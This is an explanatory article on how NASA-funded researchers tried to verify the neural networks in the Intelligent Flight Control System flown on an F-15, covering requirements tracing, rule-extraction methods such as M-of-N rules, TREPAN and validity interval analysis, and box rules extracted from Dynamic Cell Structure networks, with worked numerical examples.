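# Rule extraction and sensitivity analysis for reviewing NASA's flight-control neural networks

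## The flight-control networks that reviewers could not read

Rule extraction and sensitivity analysis are two ways of examining a trained neural network, a program whose behaviour depends mostly on a table of numbers called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the program's outputs match a set of examples. Rule extraction turns the network into if-then statements that a person can read. Sensitivity analysis measures how fast the network's outputs change when its inputs or weights change. In the early 2000s NASA paid researchers to work on both methods with the Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) in mind, an experimental controller that flew on a heavily modified F-15 fighter at NASA's Dryden Flight Research Center in California. They hoped that reviewers could then check a network against its requirements, much as they check ordinary flight code.

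The controller grew out of an older effort to keep damaged aircraft flying. In May 1983 an Israeli F-15 lost almost its entire right wing in a mid-air collision, and its pilot still landed it, at about 250 knots. Tomayko's account, *The Story of Self-Repairing Flight Control Systems*, describes how that landing raised interest in software that could reconfigure a damaged aircraft's controls. The US Air Force and NASA tested a first version on another F-15 in 1989 and 1990. It depended on very large lookup tables of the aircraft's properties. When engineers at McDonnell Douglas, the plane's maker, replaced the tables with neural networks, the software shrank by a factor of nearly 40 and modelled the aircraft more accurately, but a person could no longer read the aircraft's properties from a table.

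### How engineers check flight software

NASA verifies software by checking that it meets its written requirements, and validates it by checking that it serves its purpose. *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems* (Mackall, Nelson and Schumman, 2002), a guide written with the IFCS in mind, uses the usual slogans, "build the product right" for verification and "build the right product" for validation.

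Much of verification depends on requirements tracing. Engineers write down each requirement and record which part of the design and which lines of code meet it. They also record which requirement justifies each piece of code. These records reveal requirements that no code meets and code that nobody asked for, which is also a concern in an aircraft. The industry guidance DO-178B covers how to show that airborne software complies with aircraft certification rules. For its larger projects, NASA adds independent verification and validation, in which an organisation that neither develops nor buys the software repeats the checks. A draft NASA procedure of the time required this for every crewed mission and every program costing more than $100 million.

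On ordinary code the method works well, and the specification for one of the IFCS networks happens to contain a good example. Before the network receives the sideslip angle (how far to one side of the nose the oncoming air arrives), the software must replace any value above 10 degrees with 10. A programmer can meet that requirement in one line:

`if (beta > 10.0) beta = 10.0;`

A reviewer can find the line, read it, trace it to its sentence in the specification and try it at 9.9 and 10.1 degrees.

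The conventional parts of the IFCS went through this kind of scrutiny and more. By Tomayko's account, the engineers tested every logic path in each module of the control program. They also had another engineer code the same algorithms from scratch, then compared the two versions' outputs. Nearly all the discrepancies came from the compiler and linker, the tools that translate source code for the machine, and only a few came from the code itself.

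### Why a table of weights defeats inspection

The specification for the same network also requires that the error in any output not exceed 15 percent and that the average error stay below 5 percent. Whether the network meets this requirement depends on all of its weights together, not on any single line of code.

A toy network makes the difficulty plain. It is far smaller than the real ones, its weights are invented, and it has a single input *m*, the Mach number (speed as a multiple of the speed of sound):

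$$y = 2.0\,\tanh(1.5m - 1.0) \;-\; 1.2\,\tanh(0.8m + 0.3)$$

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and +1. The formula gives −1.215 at Mach 0.5 and 0.307 at Mach 1.2. If a requirement fixes the correct output at Mach 0.5, a reviewer can't trace that requirement to any one of the six numbers, because the output depends on all of them. Each weight also affects the output across the flight envelope. Raising the 1.5 to 1.6 changes the output at Mach 0.5 to −1.120, but it also changes the output at Mach 1.2 to 0.431, where the reviewer had no complaint. Nor does a weight have a fixed meaning, because different sets of weights can produce the same function. For example, reversing the signs of the 2.0, the 1.5 and the −1.0 leaves every output unchanged, because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x).

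A lookup table has neither problem. Each entry belongs to one flight condition, and anyone with the wind-tunnel data can check it.

Taylor, Darrah and Moats (2003), in *Verification and validation of neural networks*, describe the common view of a network as a "black box" that falls outside the established ways of developing and certifying software. Mackall and colleagues report that NASA researchers had split the network code into modules that a tester could examine, but add that this kind of examination applies to the network's software and not to its training. The code that multiplies and adds is short enough for a reviewer to read in an afternoon, but it would be the same even if the weights were wrong. Mackall and colleagues call for better tracing tools for neural networks and suggest that graphs of a network's output might serve as evidence, though they note that typical tracking tools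 had no way to number or store a graph.

The remaining option is testing. The IFCS engineers had a detailed simulation of the aircraft, so they could generate as many test points as they liked, including points between those used in training. Taylor and colleagues consider such testing adequate for most neural networks but not for systems on which a life or a mission depends, and an aircraft's flight controller is one of those.

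### The two networks on the F-15

Both kinds of network in the IFCS worked with aerodynamic derivatives, numbers that describe how much a force or turning moment on the aircraft changes when a flight variable changes or a control surface moves. One derivative, written $C_{m_\alpha}$, relates the pitching moment, which raises or lowers the nose, to the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Another relates the pitching moment to the stabilators, the moving horizontal surfaces at the tail. A value of −0.01 for the stabilator derivative, roughly the size seen in the IFCS flights, means that one more degree of stabilator lowers the pitching-moment coefficient by 0.01. The flight controller used 26 derivatives as its model of the airplane and calculated from them how far to move each surface to get the response the pilot wanted.

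The pre-trained network supplied the baseline values. Engineers trained it on the ground with wind-tunnel data, then froze its weights. It used tanh units like those in the toy example, but many more of them. Its specification lists eight inputs: Mach number, altitude, angle of attack, sideslip, and the positions of the stabilators, canards (small wings ahead of the main ones), rudders and ailerons. Each sub-network used three to five of these inputs. *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System* (Williams-Hayes, 2004) calls the network a table lookup, which is a fair description because it takes in a flight condition and returns a set of derivatives. The network supplied these derivatives to the controller on 15 flights in March and April 1999.

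Those flights also produced the best example of an error that a reviewer could miss. The pilots liked the handling in roll but found it degraded in pitch. The team realised only after the flights had ended that it had trained the network on wind-tunnel data for rectangular engine nozzles, although the aircraft by then had round ones. Reviewers could not have found this error by inspecting the weights. Readable rules alone would not have revealed it either, because the error was in the data, and someone would have had to compare the rules with figures for the round nozzles. When the program resumed in 2001, the team left the error in place to test whether the second network could find and correct it.

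That second network, a Dynamic Cell Structure (DCS), learned during flight. A DCS divides the space of flight conditions into cells and can add new ones as data arrive. Charles Jorgensen at NASA's Ames Research Center had described its use for F-15 derivatives in *Direct Adaptive Aircraft Control Using Dynamic Cell Structure Neural Networks* (1997). The network's inputs, which resembled those of the pre-trained network, were Mach number, altitude, angle of attack, sideslip and surface positions. Its outputs were corrections to the baseline derivatives.

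Hageman, Smith and Stachowiak (2003), in *Integration of Online Parameter Identification and Neural Network for In-Flight Adaptive Control*, give the clearest account of how the parts fitted together:

1. A parameter identification program compared the aircraft's motion with the movements of its control surfaces over the last ten seconds and estimated the derivatives from the comparison.
2. The system subtracted the pre-trained network's values, averaged over the same ten seconds. The remainder was the error in the baseline.
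3. If the estimate passed a set of statistical tests, the DCS trained on that error and stored it under the flight condition at which it arose.
4. At every moment the DCS recalled a correction for the current flight condition, and the system added it to the current baseline value.

In symbols, the controller was to receive

$$d(x,t) = P(x) + D_t(x)$$

where *x* is the flight condition (with the surface positions), *P* the pre-trained network and *D<sub>t</sub>* the DCS as it stood at time *t*. The sum went to a controller known as SOFFT (stochastic optimal feedforward and feedback technology), which used the derivatives to recompute its feedback gains, the factors that set how strongly it reacted to a deviation.

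The scheme worked in simulation. Hageman and colleagues had a pilot fly a pitch manoeuvre, then altered $C_{m_\alpha}$ in the simulated aircraft to mimic damage or a bad model. With the pre-trained network alone, the aircraft no longer followed the commanded pitch rate. They then switched on the online learning, and the pilot made one quick set of pitch, roll and yaw inputs to give the system data to learn from. In the next pitch manoeuvre, the aircraft followed the command closely. This was a single case at nearly constant speed and height, so it is little evidence of how reliably the system would work.

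During the flights of summer 2003, the DCS recorded its corrections on board and sent them to the ground, but did not pass them to the controller. The data were still relevant to the nozzle mistake, because Williams-Hayes found that parameter identification had shifted $C_{m_\alpha}$ by more than 50 percent from its baseline value. The flight version of the parameter identification program estimated only 13 of the 26 derivatives, because it is hard to separate the effects of surfaces that move together under a pilot's commands. The other 13 stayed at their baseline values.

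With its weights frozen, the pre-trained network is a fixed function of its present inputs, as Mackall and colleagues point out, so the same flight condition always gives the same derivatives. NASA's own publications of the period call neural network software "non-deterministic", and Tomayko writes that a network may give different outputs for the same inputs, but both descriptions are misleading for this network. It is hard to review because nobody can read it. Nobody can read the DCS either, and it also changes during flight, as the subscript *t* in the formula indicates. In one of the simulated runs it started with no cells and ended with 19, and a run over other flight conditions would have built a different network. The DCS at landing therefore differs from the one a reviewer approved before takeoff.

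### The reviewers and their two questions

The IFCS was a joint project of Dryden, Ames, Boeing's Phantom Works (Boeing had by then bought McDonnell Douglas), West Virginia University and the Institute for Scientific Research in Fairmont, West Virginia. NASA's 2002 documents list the institute as the Institute for Software Research. Dryden flew the aircraft and adapted the DCS code that Ames had written. Boeing implemented the controller. The university developed an F-15 simulator that later supplied data for the rule extraction experiments. *Intelligent Flight Control System* (2002), a NASA fact sheet for the public, lists ways to verify and validate neural networks as a secondary goal, behind the flight demonstration.

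The job of finding those ways fell largely to the institute in Fairmont. Taylor (2005), in *Methods and Procedures for the Verification and Validation of Artificial Neural Networks*, a book that came out of this research, states that no standard existed for checking systems built on neural networks, and that NASA's Independent Verification and Validation Facility had contracted the institute to produce a comprehensive guide. NASA research grant NAG5-12069 funded the institute's first work on extracting rules from the DCS. The institute had written the project's software requirements and interface documents in 2001, and its researchers later compared the extracted rules against them. Writing those documents gave the institute an unusually good knowledge of what the networks were for, but made it somewhat less independent of the people who built them.

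NASA wanted to know whether a system containing a neural network would "behave in a known, consistent and correct manner", as Darrah, Taylor and Skias put it in *Rule Extraction From Dynamic Cell Structure Neural Networks*. For the IFCS, that meant answering two questions.

To check a requirement, such as a permitted range for a derivative between two Mach numbers, a reviewer needs a statement about the network that covers the same flight conditions. An if-then rule provides one if it describes the network faithfully, whereas individual test points do not, however many there are.

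Sensitivity analysis examines how a network's output changes when an input changes. Sensors are never exact, and a reading of the angle of attack may be off by a fraction of a degree. If the network returns very different derivatives for two almost identical readings, the jump passes into the controller's gains and from there to the control surfaces. Mackall and colleagues treat a large response to a small change as a warning of trouble. Engineers can check the pre-trained network for such responses once, on the ground. For the DCS, the check covers the network only as it was at one moment, and a few seconds of further learning can make the results out of date.

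## Ways of extracting rules from a network, and how they are judged

An extracted rule helps a reviewer only if it describes the network faithfully. By 2002 researchers had spent more than a decade looking for ways to write such rules, though few had aircraft in mind. Many worked on networks that diagnosed disease or recognised genes, and they wanted to know how a network reached its decisions or what it had discovered in the data. *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) defines the task in terms that also suit flight control, as using a trained network and its training data to produce a description that people can understand and that closely approximates the network's predictions.

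### The 1995 taxonomy

Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) classified the rule-extraction methods of the time in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*. Later researchers kept their scheme, which Tickle, Andrews and colleagues (1998) call the ADT taxonomy in *Truth will come to light*.

Rule-extraction methods are often classified by translucency, the degree to which they use the network's internal structure. Decompositional methods derive rules for each unit from its weights, then join them into a chain from the network's inputs to its outputs. Pedagogical methods ignore the weights. They run the network on many inputs and look for rules that reproduce its outputs. Eclectic methods combine the two approaches.

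*Logistic Model Tree Extraction From Artificial Neural Networks* (Dancey, Bandar and McLean, 2007) lists the other dimensions as the form of the rules, the need for a special training procedure, the amount of computation and the quality of the rules. The need for special training matters a good deal in a review because the reviewer receives a finished network. A method that works only on specially trained networks is no use to a reviewer who can't retrain the one that will fly.

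### Accuracy, fidelity and the other measures

The taxonomy's measures of quality are accuracy, fidelity, consistency and comprehensibility. Write *R*(*x*) for the answer that the rules give at an input *x*, *N*(*x*) for the network's answer and *c*(*x*) for the correct one. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = P\big(R(x) = c(x)\big), \qquad \text{fidelity} = P\big(R(x) = N(x)\big)$$

where *P* is the probability over the inputs that the network will meet. Researchers estimate both from test cases that they kept out of the training and the extraction. A method is consistent if it yields the same rules after engineers train the network afresh. Comprehensibility has no agreed measure, so researchers usually count the rules or the conditions in them. Coverage, which the taxonomy does not list, is the part of the input space for which at least one rule applies.

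These definitions suit a network that sorts inputs into classes. An IFCS network outputs a number for an aerodynamic derivative, and a rule will almost never match it exactly, so the "same answer" has to mean the same within a stated tolerance.

It is easy to confuse accuracy with fidelity. Suppose that a network judges whether a derivative is high (H) or low (L) in ten flight conditions, and that two rule sets claim to describe it:

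| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | H | H | H | H | H | L | L | L | L | L | | |
| Network | H | H | H | L | L | L | L | L | H | L | 70% | |
| Rule set A | H | H | H | H | H | L | L | L | L | H | 90% | 60% |
| Rule set B | H | H | H | L | L | L | L | L | H | L | 70% | 100% |

Rule set A is accurate but unfaithful, while rule set B is perfectly faithful and so is wrong in the same three conditions as the network. Rules can also be as accurate as the network and still often disagree with it. Rules that failed in conditions 1, 2 and 3 would match the network's 70 percent accuracy but agree with it in only four of the ten conditions.

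A reviewer should prefer B, because the aircraft flies with the network and not with the rules. Checking B against wind-tunnel data will reveal three errors that the network makes, whereas checking A will miss those three and reveal one that the network does not make. Rules that gave the right derivatives for round nozzles would have hidden the nozzle mistake on the F-15, while faithful rules would have reproduced the wrong values, which a reviewer could then have caught.

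High fidelity also lets a reviewer carry a finding about the rules over to the network. One of them can be right where the other is wrong only in cases where they disagree, so

$$|\,\text{accuracy of rules} - \text{accuracy of network}\,| \;\le\; 1 - \text{fidelity}$$

If the rules are right in 95 percent of cases and agree with the network in 98 percent, the network is right in at least 93 percent. For rule set A, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 50 percent, which is no better than guessing between H and L.

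### Reading the weights: M-of-N rules

Craven gives an example of a unit small enough to work out by hand. It has five inputs, each 0 for false or 1 for true, and it switches on when

$$6x_1 + 4x_2 + 4x_3 + 0x_4 - 4x_5 - 9 > 0$$

Suppose *x*₁ and *x*₂ are true and *x*₅ is false. The sum is then 6 + 4 − 9 = 1, and *x*₃ and *x*₄ cannot lower it, so the unit is on whatever their values. This gives the rule "if *x*₁ and *x*₂ and not *x*₅, then the unit is on." Without "not *x*₅" the rule would fail, because the sum could drop to −3. Two more rules complete the description. One requires *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃, and the other requires *x*₁, *x*₃ and not *x*₅.

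The search for such rules grows quickly with the number of inputs. Each input can appear in a rule as true, as false or not at all, so *n* inputs allow 3ⁿ combinations, or 59,049 for ten inputs. In an early method published in 1988, Saito and Nakano kept the search small by limiting the number of conditions in a rule. Craven points out that their test could then accept a rule that the network does not obey.

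Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik at the University of Wisconsin used a more compact kind of rule, the M-of-N rule, which applies when at least M of its N listed conditions are true. Their method begins before the network exists:

1. They write down what experts already know about the problem as if-then rules, and build a network whose starting weights encode those rules.
2. They train the network on examples, which corrects the weights.
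3. For each unit, they group weights of similar size and treat the members of a group as interchangeable.
4. They delete any group that never affects the classification of a training example.
5. They look for an M-of-N statement that expresses what the remaining groups do.

The weights in Craven's unit already fall into groups. The 6 forms its own group, and the 0 can be ignored. The −4 on *x*₅ can be grouped with the two 4s if the condition is rewritten as "not *x*₅", because −4*x*₅ equals 4(1 − *x*₅) − 4. The unit is then on when 6*x*₁ + 4*k* > 13, where *k* is how many of *x*₂, *x*₃ and "not *x*₅" are true. If *x*₁ is false, even *k* = 3 gives only 12, which is too low. If *x*₁ is true, *k* = 2 gives 14, which is enough. So one rule replaces all three: if *x*₁ and at least 2 of {*x*₂, *x*₃, not *x*₅}, then the unit is on. Longer lists can reduce the number of rules further, and a single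 5-of-10 rule replaces 252 ordinary ones.

Trained weights are seldom tidy enough to give a simple rule. In *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*, Alexander and Mozer reproduce a rule that Towell and Shavlik extracted from a network for recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene starts. The rule multiplies each of seven counts by its own weight and applies when the sum is above 10. A reader still has to do the network's arithmetic to use it, and Alexander and Mozer doubt that it is fully symbolic.

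Their own method replaces each unit with the nearest ideal M-of-N pattern. Nobody could try all the patterns, since a unit with 20 inputs has more than 46 billion of them. They showed that if the inputs take the values −1 and +1, the unit's actual weights narrow the candidates to 110. For a promoter network with 228 inputs and four hidden units, the method produced a single 5-of-N rule. It was right on 87.6 percent of test cases, against 94.2 percent for the network and the 93 to 96 percent that Towell and Shavlik had reported. On two other problems the rules nearly matched their networks:

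- 95.9 against 95.7 percent for guessing the party of members of Congress from their votes
- 95.2 against 95.8 percent for diagnosing breast tumours

These figures measure accuracy and give only limited information about fidelity, because two classifiers that are each right about 96 percent of the time can disagree on about 8 percent of cases.

The approach fits the IFCS's pre-trained network badly. It treats each unit as either on or off, but Craven notes that hidden units in trained networks often use the values in between. A network that returns a derivative has to use them. The grouping of weights also depends on the starting rules, but the engineers trained the IFCS network on wind-tunnel data.

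Craven mentions a family of networks that are much easier to read because each hidden unit responds to only one region of the input space. Each unit translates directly into a rule, so no search is needed. The LREX algorithm uses this property, as does the one that NASA's contractors wrote for the DCS.

### Querying the network: TREPAN

Craven and Shavlik (1994), in *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, treated rule extraction as a learning problem in which the examples come from the network, without analyzing its weights. A program can calculate the network's output for any input, so it can generate as many examples as it needs from any part of the input space. Their experiments showed that this took less work than searching through possible rules.

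The successor to that method, TREPAN, produces a decision tree, a branching series of tests in which each path from the top to an end point, or leaf, amounts to one rule. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, describe how it works:

1. The program runs the network on every training example and replaces the recorded answer with the network's output. From then on the tree learns to copy the network, mistakes included.
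2. It models how each input varies in the training data and draws new inputs from that model. For a point partway down the tree, it draws only inputs that pass the tests above that point. It considers at least 1,000 cases before it chooses a test.
3. It picks the yes-or-no test that best separates the classes and tries to improve it by adding conditions one at a time, which turns it into an M-of-N test.
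4. It extends the tree next at the point with the highest score, which is the share of inputs that reach the point multiplied by the share of those on which tree and network disagree.
5. It turns a point into a leaf once nearly all the cases there seem to belong to one class, and it stops when the tree has 15 tests.

The score in step 4 makes the tree grow first where it can gain the most fidelity. If 40 percent of inputs reach one point and the tree agrees with the network on 90 percent of them, the score is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. If only 10 percent of inputs reach another point and the tree agrees with the network on half of them, the score is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so the tree grows there first.

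On four problems the trees agreed with their networks on between 85.7 and 95.9 percent of test cases. For his thesis Craven allowed up to 31 tests per tree and raised the minimum number of cases behind each test to 10,000. He applied TREPAN to six problems:

| Problem | Weights and biases in the network (average) | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-coding DNA | 2,641 | 94.1% | 93.1% | 94.1% |
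| Heart disease | 267 | 84.5% | 83.2% | 96.0% |
| Stress in English words | 2,342 | 87.2% | 83.9% | 91.0% |
| DNA promoters | 2,277 | 90.6% | 87.4% | 89.1% |
| Telephone line faults | 10,839 (20 networks together) | 65.3% | 63.3% | 89.3% |
| Party of members of Congress | 673 | 92.2% | 91.3% | 96.8% |

The trees stayed small, averaging between 9 and 26 tests, even for the telephone problem, in which 20 networks voted on each answer. The rules for that problem were faithful but often wrong, because the tree agreed with the networks nine times out of ten and the networks got a third of the faults wrong.

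TREPAN assigns classes, which limits how it could be used for an aircraft. When Craven applied it to a network that forecast the dollar-mark exchange rate as a number, the tree showed only whether the network predicted a rise or a fall. A similar tree could show when a derivative lies above or below a limit, but not whether the derivative is within 15 percent of the correct value, the accuracy the IFCS specification required.

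The fidelity figures are too low for a flight controller, but even a perfect score would not show that the rules match the network closely enough. Suppose a tree and its network agreed on all 1,000 test cases. As a rule of thumb, *n* agreements without an exception show with 95 percent confidence that the disagreement rate is below about 3/*n*, here 0.3 percent. A controller that consulted the network ten times a second would do so 36,000 times in an hour, and at a rate of 0.3 percent the tree and the network would disagree 108 times. These disagreements would probably cluster, because successive flight conditions are so alike.

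Even this estimate holds only for conditions like the test cases. Craven wanted his test cases to reflect how often each situation occurs in practice, which is sensible for judging a diagnosis program. But the IFCS was meant to help an aircraft after damage, and flight data or wind-tunnel runs would represent such conditions poorly if at all. Drawing extra inputs does not remove the problem, because TREPAN models them on the training data. TREPAN also uses a statistical criterion to create leaves. With the published settings, it requires 95 percent confidence that at least 95 percent of the cases at a leaf share a class.

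### Proving a rule: validity interval analysis

Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* describes validity interval analysis, which handles whole ranges of inputs at once and so does not have to sample. It gives each unit an interval within which its value must lie, then narrows the intervals by working forwards and backwards through the layers. The method has features of both main kinds in the taxonomy, since it needs every weight but its rules link the network's inputs directly to its output.

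Take a single unit that computes 2*x*₁ − *x*₂, with both inputs between 0 and 1. The result is smallest when *x*₁ is as low and *x*₂ as high as possible, which gives 2·0 − 1 = −1. It is largest in the opposite case, 2·1 − 0 = 2. So the interval is [−1, 2]. The same reasoning works for any number of inputs. If input *k* lies between *a<sub>k</sub>* and *b<sub>k</sub>*, the lower end is

$$\sum_{w_k>0} w_k a_k + \sum_{w_k<0} w_k b_k + \theta$$

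where *θ* is the unit's constant term, and exchanging *a<sub>k</sub>* and *b<sub>k</sub>* gives the upper end. Most units then pass the sum through an S-shaped function. Thrun uses 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>), which always rises with *z*, so it is enough to convert the two ends, and [−1, 2] becomes roughly [0.27, 0.88]. Two short calculations have covered every possible pair of inputs, including all those that no tester would have tried.

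The backward phase starts from a limit on the output. Suppose the unit's output is below 0.5, which means 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ is negative. Then 2*x*₁ is less than *x*₂, which is at most 1, so *x*₁ is below 0.5 and its interval shrinks from [0, 1] to [0, 0.5].

Thrun turns this into a proof by contradiction. The proof of the rule "if *x*₁ is at least 0.6, the output is at least 0.5" starts by assuming that *x*₁ is at least 0.6 but the output is below 0.5. The backward phase then requires *x*₁ to be below 0.5, which contradicts the rule's condition, so the rule holds for every input it covers. In a full network, Thrun's program finds each new limit by linear programming, a standard technique for maximising or minimising a sum under linear constraints. It repeats the two phases over all the layers until an interval is empty, which proves the rule, or until the intervals stop changing. In the second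 case the rule remains unproved, although it may still be true.

This can happen because the method keeps a separate interval for each hidden unit, which doesn't capture how the units vary together. Suppose three hidden units compute *x*₁ + *x*₂, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and the output subtracts the second and third from the first. The output is always 0. But if both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the hidden intervals are [0, 2], [0, 1] and [0, 1], which allow any output from −2 to 2. When the method tries to prove the true rule that the output stays below 0.5, the backward phase raises the lower limit of the first unit to 0.5 but can't narrow anything further, so the proof fails. Thrun acknowledges this weakness and describes the narrowing as "overly careful".

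To find rules in the first place, the program takes one input, notes the network's class for it, and widens the limits on each input in small steps, testing each wider version for a proof. The result is a box rule, which sets limits for each input separately. Thrun tried this on a network that had learned from 8,192 examples how the joint angles of a Mitsubishi robot arm determine the position of its tip. A configuration was "safe" if the tip was not below the surface of the table on which the arm stood. (He gives the network four inputs, although the arm has five joints and his rules refer to five angles, so the four is probably a slip.) Starting from joint angles of 30, 80, 20, 60 and −20 degrees, the program arrived at this rule:

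if the second angle is at most 90.5° and the third is at most 27.3°, then safe.

This one rule kept only two of the ten original limits and covered 17.1 percent of all configurations. Most rules covered far less. Together, the first 10 rules covered 30.2 percent of the space, the first 100 covered 47.8 percent, the first 1,000 covered 61.6 percent, and 10,000 covered 84.4 percent. Thrun also writes that 11 rules are enough for more than half, which does not fit these figures. The uncovered part lay mostly near the boundary between safe and unsafe, where the tip comes close to the table, which is where a reviewer would most want an answer. Because the boundary is curved, no finite number of box-shaped rules can fill the space up to it.

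Wherever the rules apply, their fidelity is 100 percent, which no amount of testing could establish. They can still be inaccurate about the real arm, because "safe" in a proved rule means that the network predicts the tip will be above the table. If that prediction is off by a centimetre, the arm may hit the table.

Proof also takes more computing. For a network of the size Thrun gives (four inputs, five hidden units and four outputs), each round takes 36 small optimisation problems, one for each end of each interval in each of the two layers of weights, and new rounds are needed each time a rule is widened. He still extracted rules from larger networks in what he calls reasonable time. He was less hopeful about readability. He doubted that any technique would ever turn arbitrary networks into short and accurate rule sets, and wrote, "Neural networks are their own best description". Later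 work on the problem's difficulty gives his view some support.

A reviewer, though, may not need rules for the whole input space. Thrun suggests taking rules from another source, such as a program that learns decision trees, and using validity interval analysis only to check them. The rules could also come from written requirements. A requirement such as "Between these two Mach numbers, this derivative stays within this range" already has the form of a box rule, so a reviewer could try to prove it directly without extracting any rules, which is how modern network verifiers work. The method could have been applied to the pre-trained network, since it requires only that each unit's function be continuous and always rise or always fall, and tanh does. It could not have been applied to the DCS as it stood, because the DCS first finds the stored point, or centroid, nearest to the current flight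 condition, and its output depends on that choice as well as on weighted sums.

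## Rules made from the ranges of the data in each cell

The DCS needed its own method, so Darrah and colleagues based one on the search for the nearest centroid. They grouped the training data by nearest centroid and wrote one rule for each group, with the smallest and largest values of each variable as its limits. The rules are as easy to read as a table of ranges. It is harder to determine whether they match the network, and this depends partly on how the network forms its cells.

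### How the DCS learns

Bruske and Sommer introduced the design in *Dynamic Cell Structures*. Each unit of the network stores a centroid, which in the F-15's network is a flight condition, for instance Mach 0.76 at 20,700 feet with an angle of attack of 2.3 degrees and almost no sideslip. Links with strengths between 0 and 1 join some pairs of centroids. For each new input *v*, the program finds the nearest centroid (called the "best matching unit") and the second nearest, then applies two learning rules.

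The Hebbian rule adjusts the links. In the version that Darrah and colleagues print, the strength *c<sub>ij</sub>* of the link between centroids *i* and *j* becomes

$$c_{ij} \;\leftarrow\; \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } i \text{ and } j \text{ are the nearest and second nearest centroids} \\ \alpha\,c_{ij} & \text{if they are not, and } \alpha\,c_{ij} > \theta \\ 0 & \text{in all other cases} \end{cases}$$

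The factor *α* is slightly below 1 and *θ* is a small threshold. Each input restores one link to full strength and weakens all the others a little, so a link that no input restores eventually disappears. For a training set of *n* examples, Bruske and Sommer recommend setting *α* to the *n*-th root of *θ*, which makes an unrestored link fade from 1 to *θ* in exactly one pass through the data. With 120 examples and a threshold of 0.1, *α* is about 0.981.

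The Kohonen rule moves the centroids. The nearest one, *w<sub>b</sub>*, shifts towards the input, and so does every centroid *w<sub>j</sub>* linked to it:

$$\Delta w_b = \varepsilon_b\,(v - w_b), \qquad \Delta w_j = \varepsilon_N\,(v - w_j)$$

Suppose the nearest centroid is at (1, 1), a linked one is at (4, 2), and the input is (2, 0.6). With rates of 0.1 and 0.01, the nearest centroid moves to (1.1, 0.96) and the linked one to (3.98, 1.986). Over many inputs, the centroids move toward where the data are.

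The network also grows. It starts with two centroids, and the program keeps a running total of the error at each. After a set number of inputs, the program finds the centroid with the largest total and whichever of its linked neighbours has the largest total. It adds a new centroid between them, links it to both, and deletes the link between the original two. If the totals measure errors in the output, new cells appear where the network's answers are worst. *DCS-Neural-Network Program for Aircraft Control and Testing* confirms that NASA's version also adds units according to accumulated error.

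### From cells to rules

Darrah and colleagues adapted LREX, which Kenneth McGarry, Stefan Wermter and John MacIntyre had written for radial basis function networks, whose units are as local as those of the DCS. Darrah and colleagues judged LREX too specialised to apply unchanged. Their modified version works as follows:

1. Train the DCS on a set of data.
2. Record which centroid is nearest to each training input.
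3. Collect the inputs that share a nearest centroid. Each collection represents one cell.
4. For each cell, find the minimum and maximum of every input variable.
5. Join these ranges with AND to form the rule's antecedent.
6. For the conclusion, give the cell's category if the network classifies, or the range of each output variable if it returns numbers.

The result is one box rule per cell. The centroids serve only to sort the data, and their coordinates never appear in the rules.

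In step 2, the listed procedure records the nearest centroids after training the network, but the accompanying text describes recording them during training. The order matters because the centroids move during training. A point may change cells, and a rule built from early records would describe outdated cells. It is safer to freeze the trained network and run all the data through it once more.

### Gaps and overlaps

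A small invented example shows how box rules and cells come apart. It has two inputs, *x* and *y*, and three centroids:

| Cell | Centroid | Training data in the cell | Box rule's antecedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5), (1.5, 1.8), (2, 0.6) | *x* from 0.5 to 2, *y* from 0.5 to 1.8 |
| B | (4, 2) | (3.2, 1), (3, 3), (4.5, 2.5) | *x* from 3 to 4.5, *y* from 1 to 3 |
| C | (2, 5) | (1.5, 3.6), (2.8, 4), (3.4, 4.5), (2, 5) | *x* from 1.5 to 3.4, *y* from 3.6 to 5 |

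The point (2.4, 1) has a squared distance of 1.96 from A's centroid, 3.56 from B's and 16.16 from C's, so the network assigns it to A. But its *x* is too large for A's box and too small for B's, and its *y* is too small for C's, so no rule covers it.

The point (3.3, 3.6) causes a worse problem. Its squared distances are 12.05 from A, 3.05 from B and 3.65 from C, so it belongs to B. But B's box stops at *y* = 3 and C's box includes the point, so the rules give C's answer without any warning.

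All ten training points lie inside the correct boxes, so the rules would score perfectly on the training data. But if both inputs can range from 0 to 5, the boxes cover 7.61 of the 25 units of area, or about 30 percent.

More data would shrink the gaps but enlarge the overlaps. If the training data had included (3.3, 3.6), B's box would have stretched up to *y* = 3.6 and the point would lie in both boxes. The boundaries between cells are usually slanted, but the sides of a box are parallel to the axes, so a box that holds a whole slanted cell must reach into its neighbours. Darrah and colleagues call their algorithm a "simplistic attempt" to capture the cells, and planned a refinement that would follow the true boundaries but make the rules somewhat harder to read.

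Neither the algorithm nor its later descriptions specify which conclusion to use when a point lies in two boxes with different conclusions. A program that implements the rules has to choose one, for instance by using the first rule that applies.

### The Iris test

Darrah and colleagues first tried the algorithm on the Iris data, a standard benchmark of 150 flowers from three species, each with four measurements. They split the flowers at random into five groups of 30, trained the DCS on four groups and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until every group had been the test set. One of the extracted rules classifies a flower as *virginica* if its sepals are 5.6 to 7.9 long and 2.2 to 3.8 wide and its petals are 4.8 to 6.9 long and 1.4 to 2.5 wide, all in centimetres.

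The rules gave the same answer as the network for 123 of the 150 test flowers, a fidelity of 82 percent. Darrah and colleagues do not report how often the network or the rules were right. In a sample this small, chance alone could move the fidelity figure by about six points either way.

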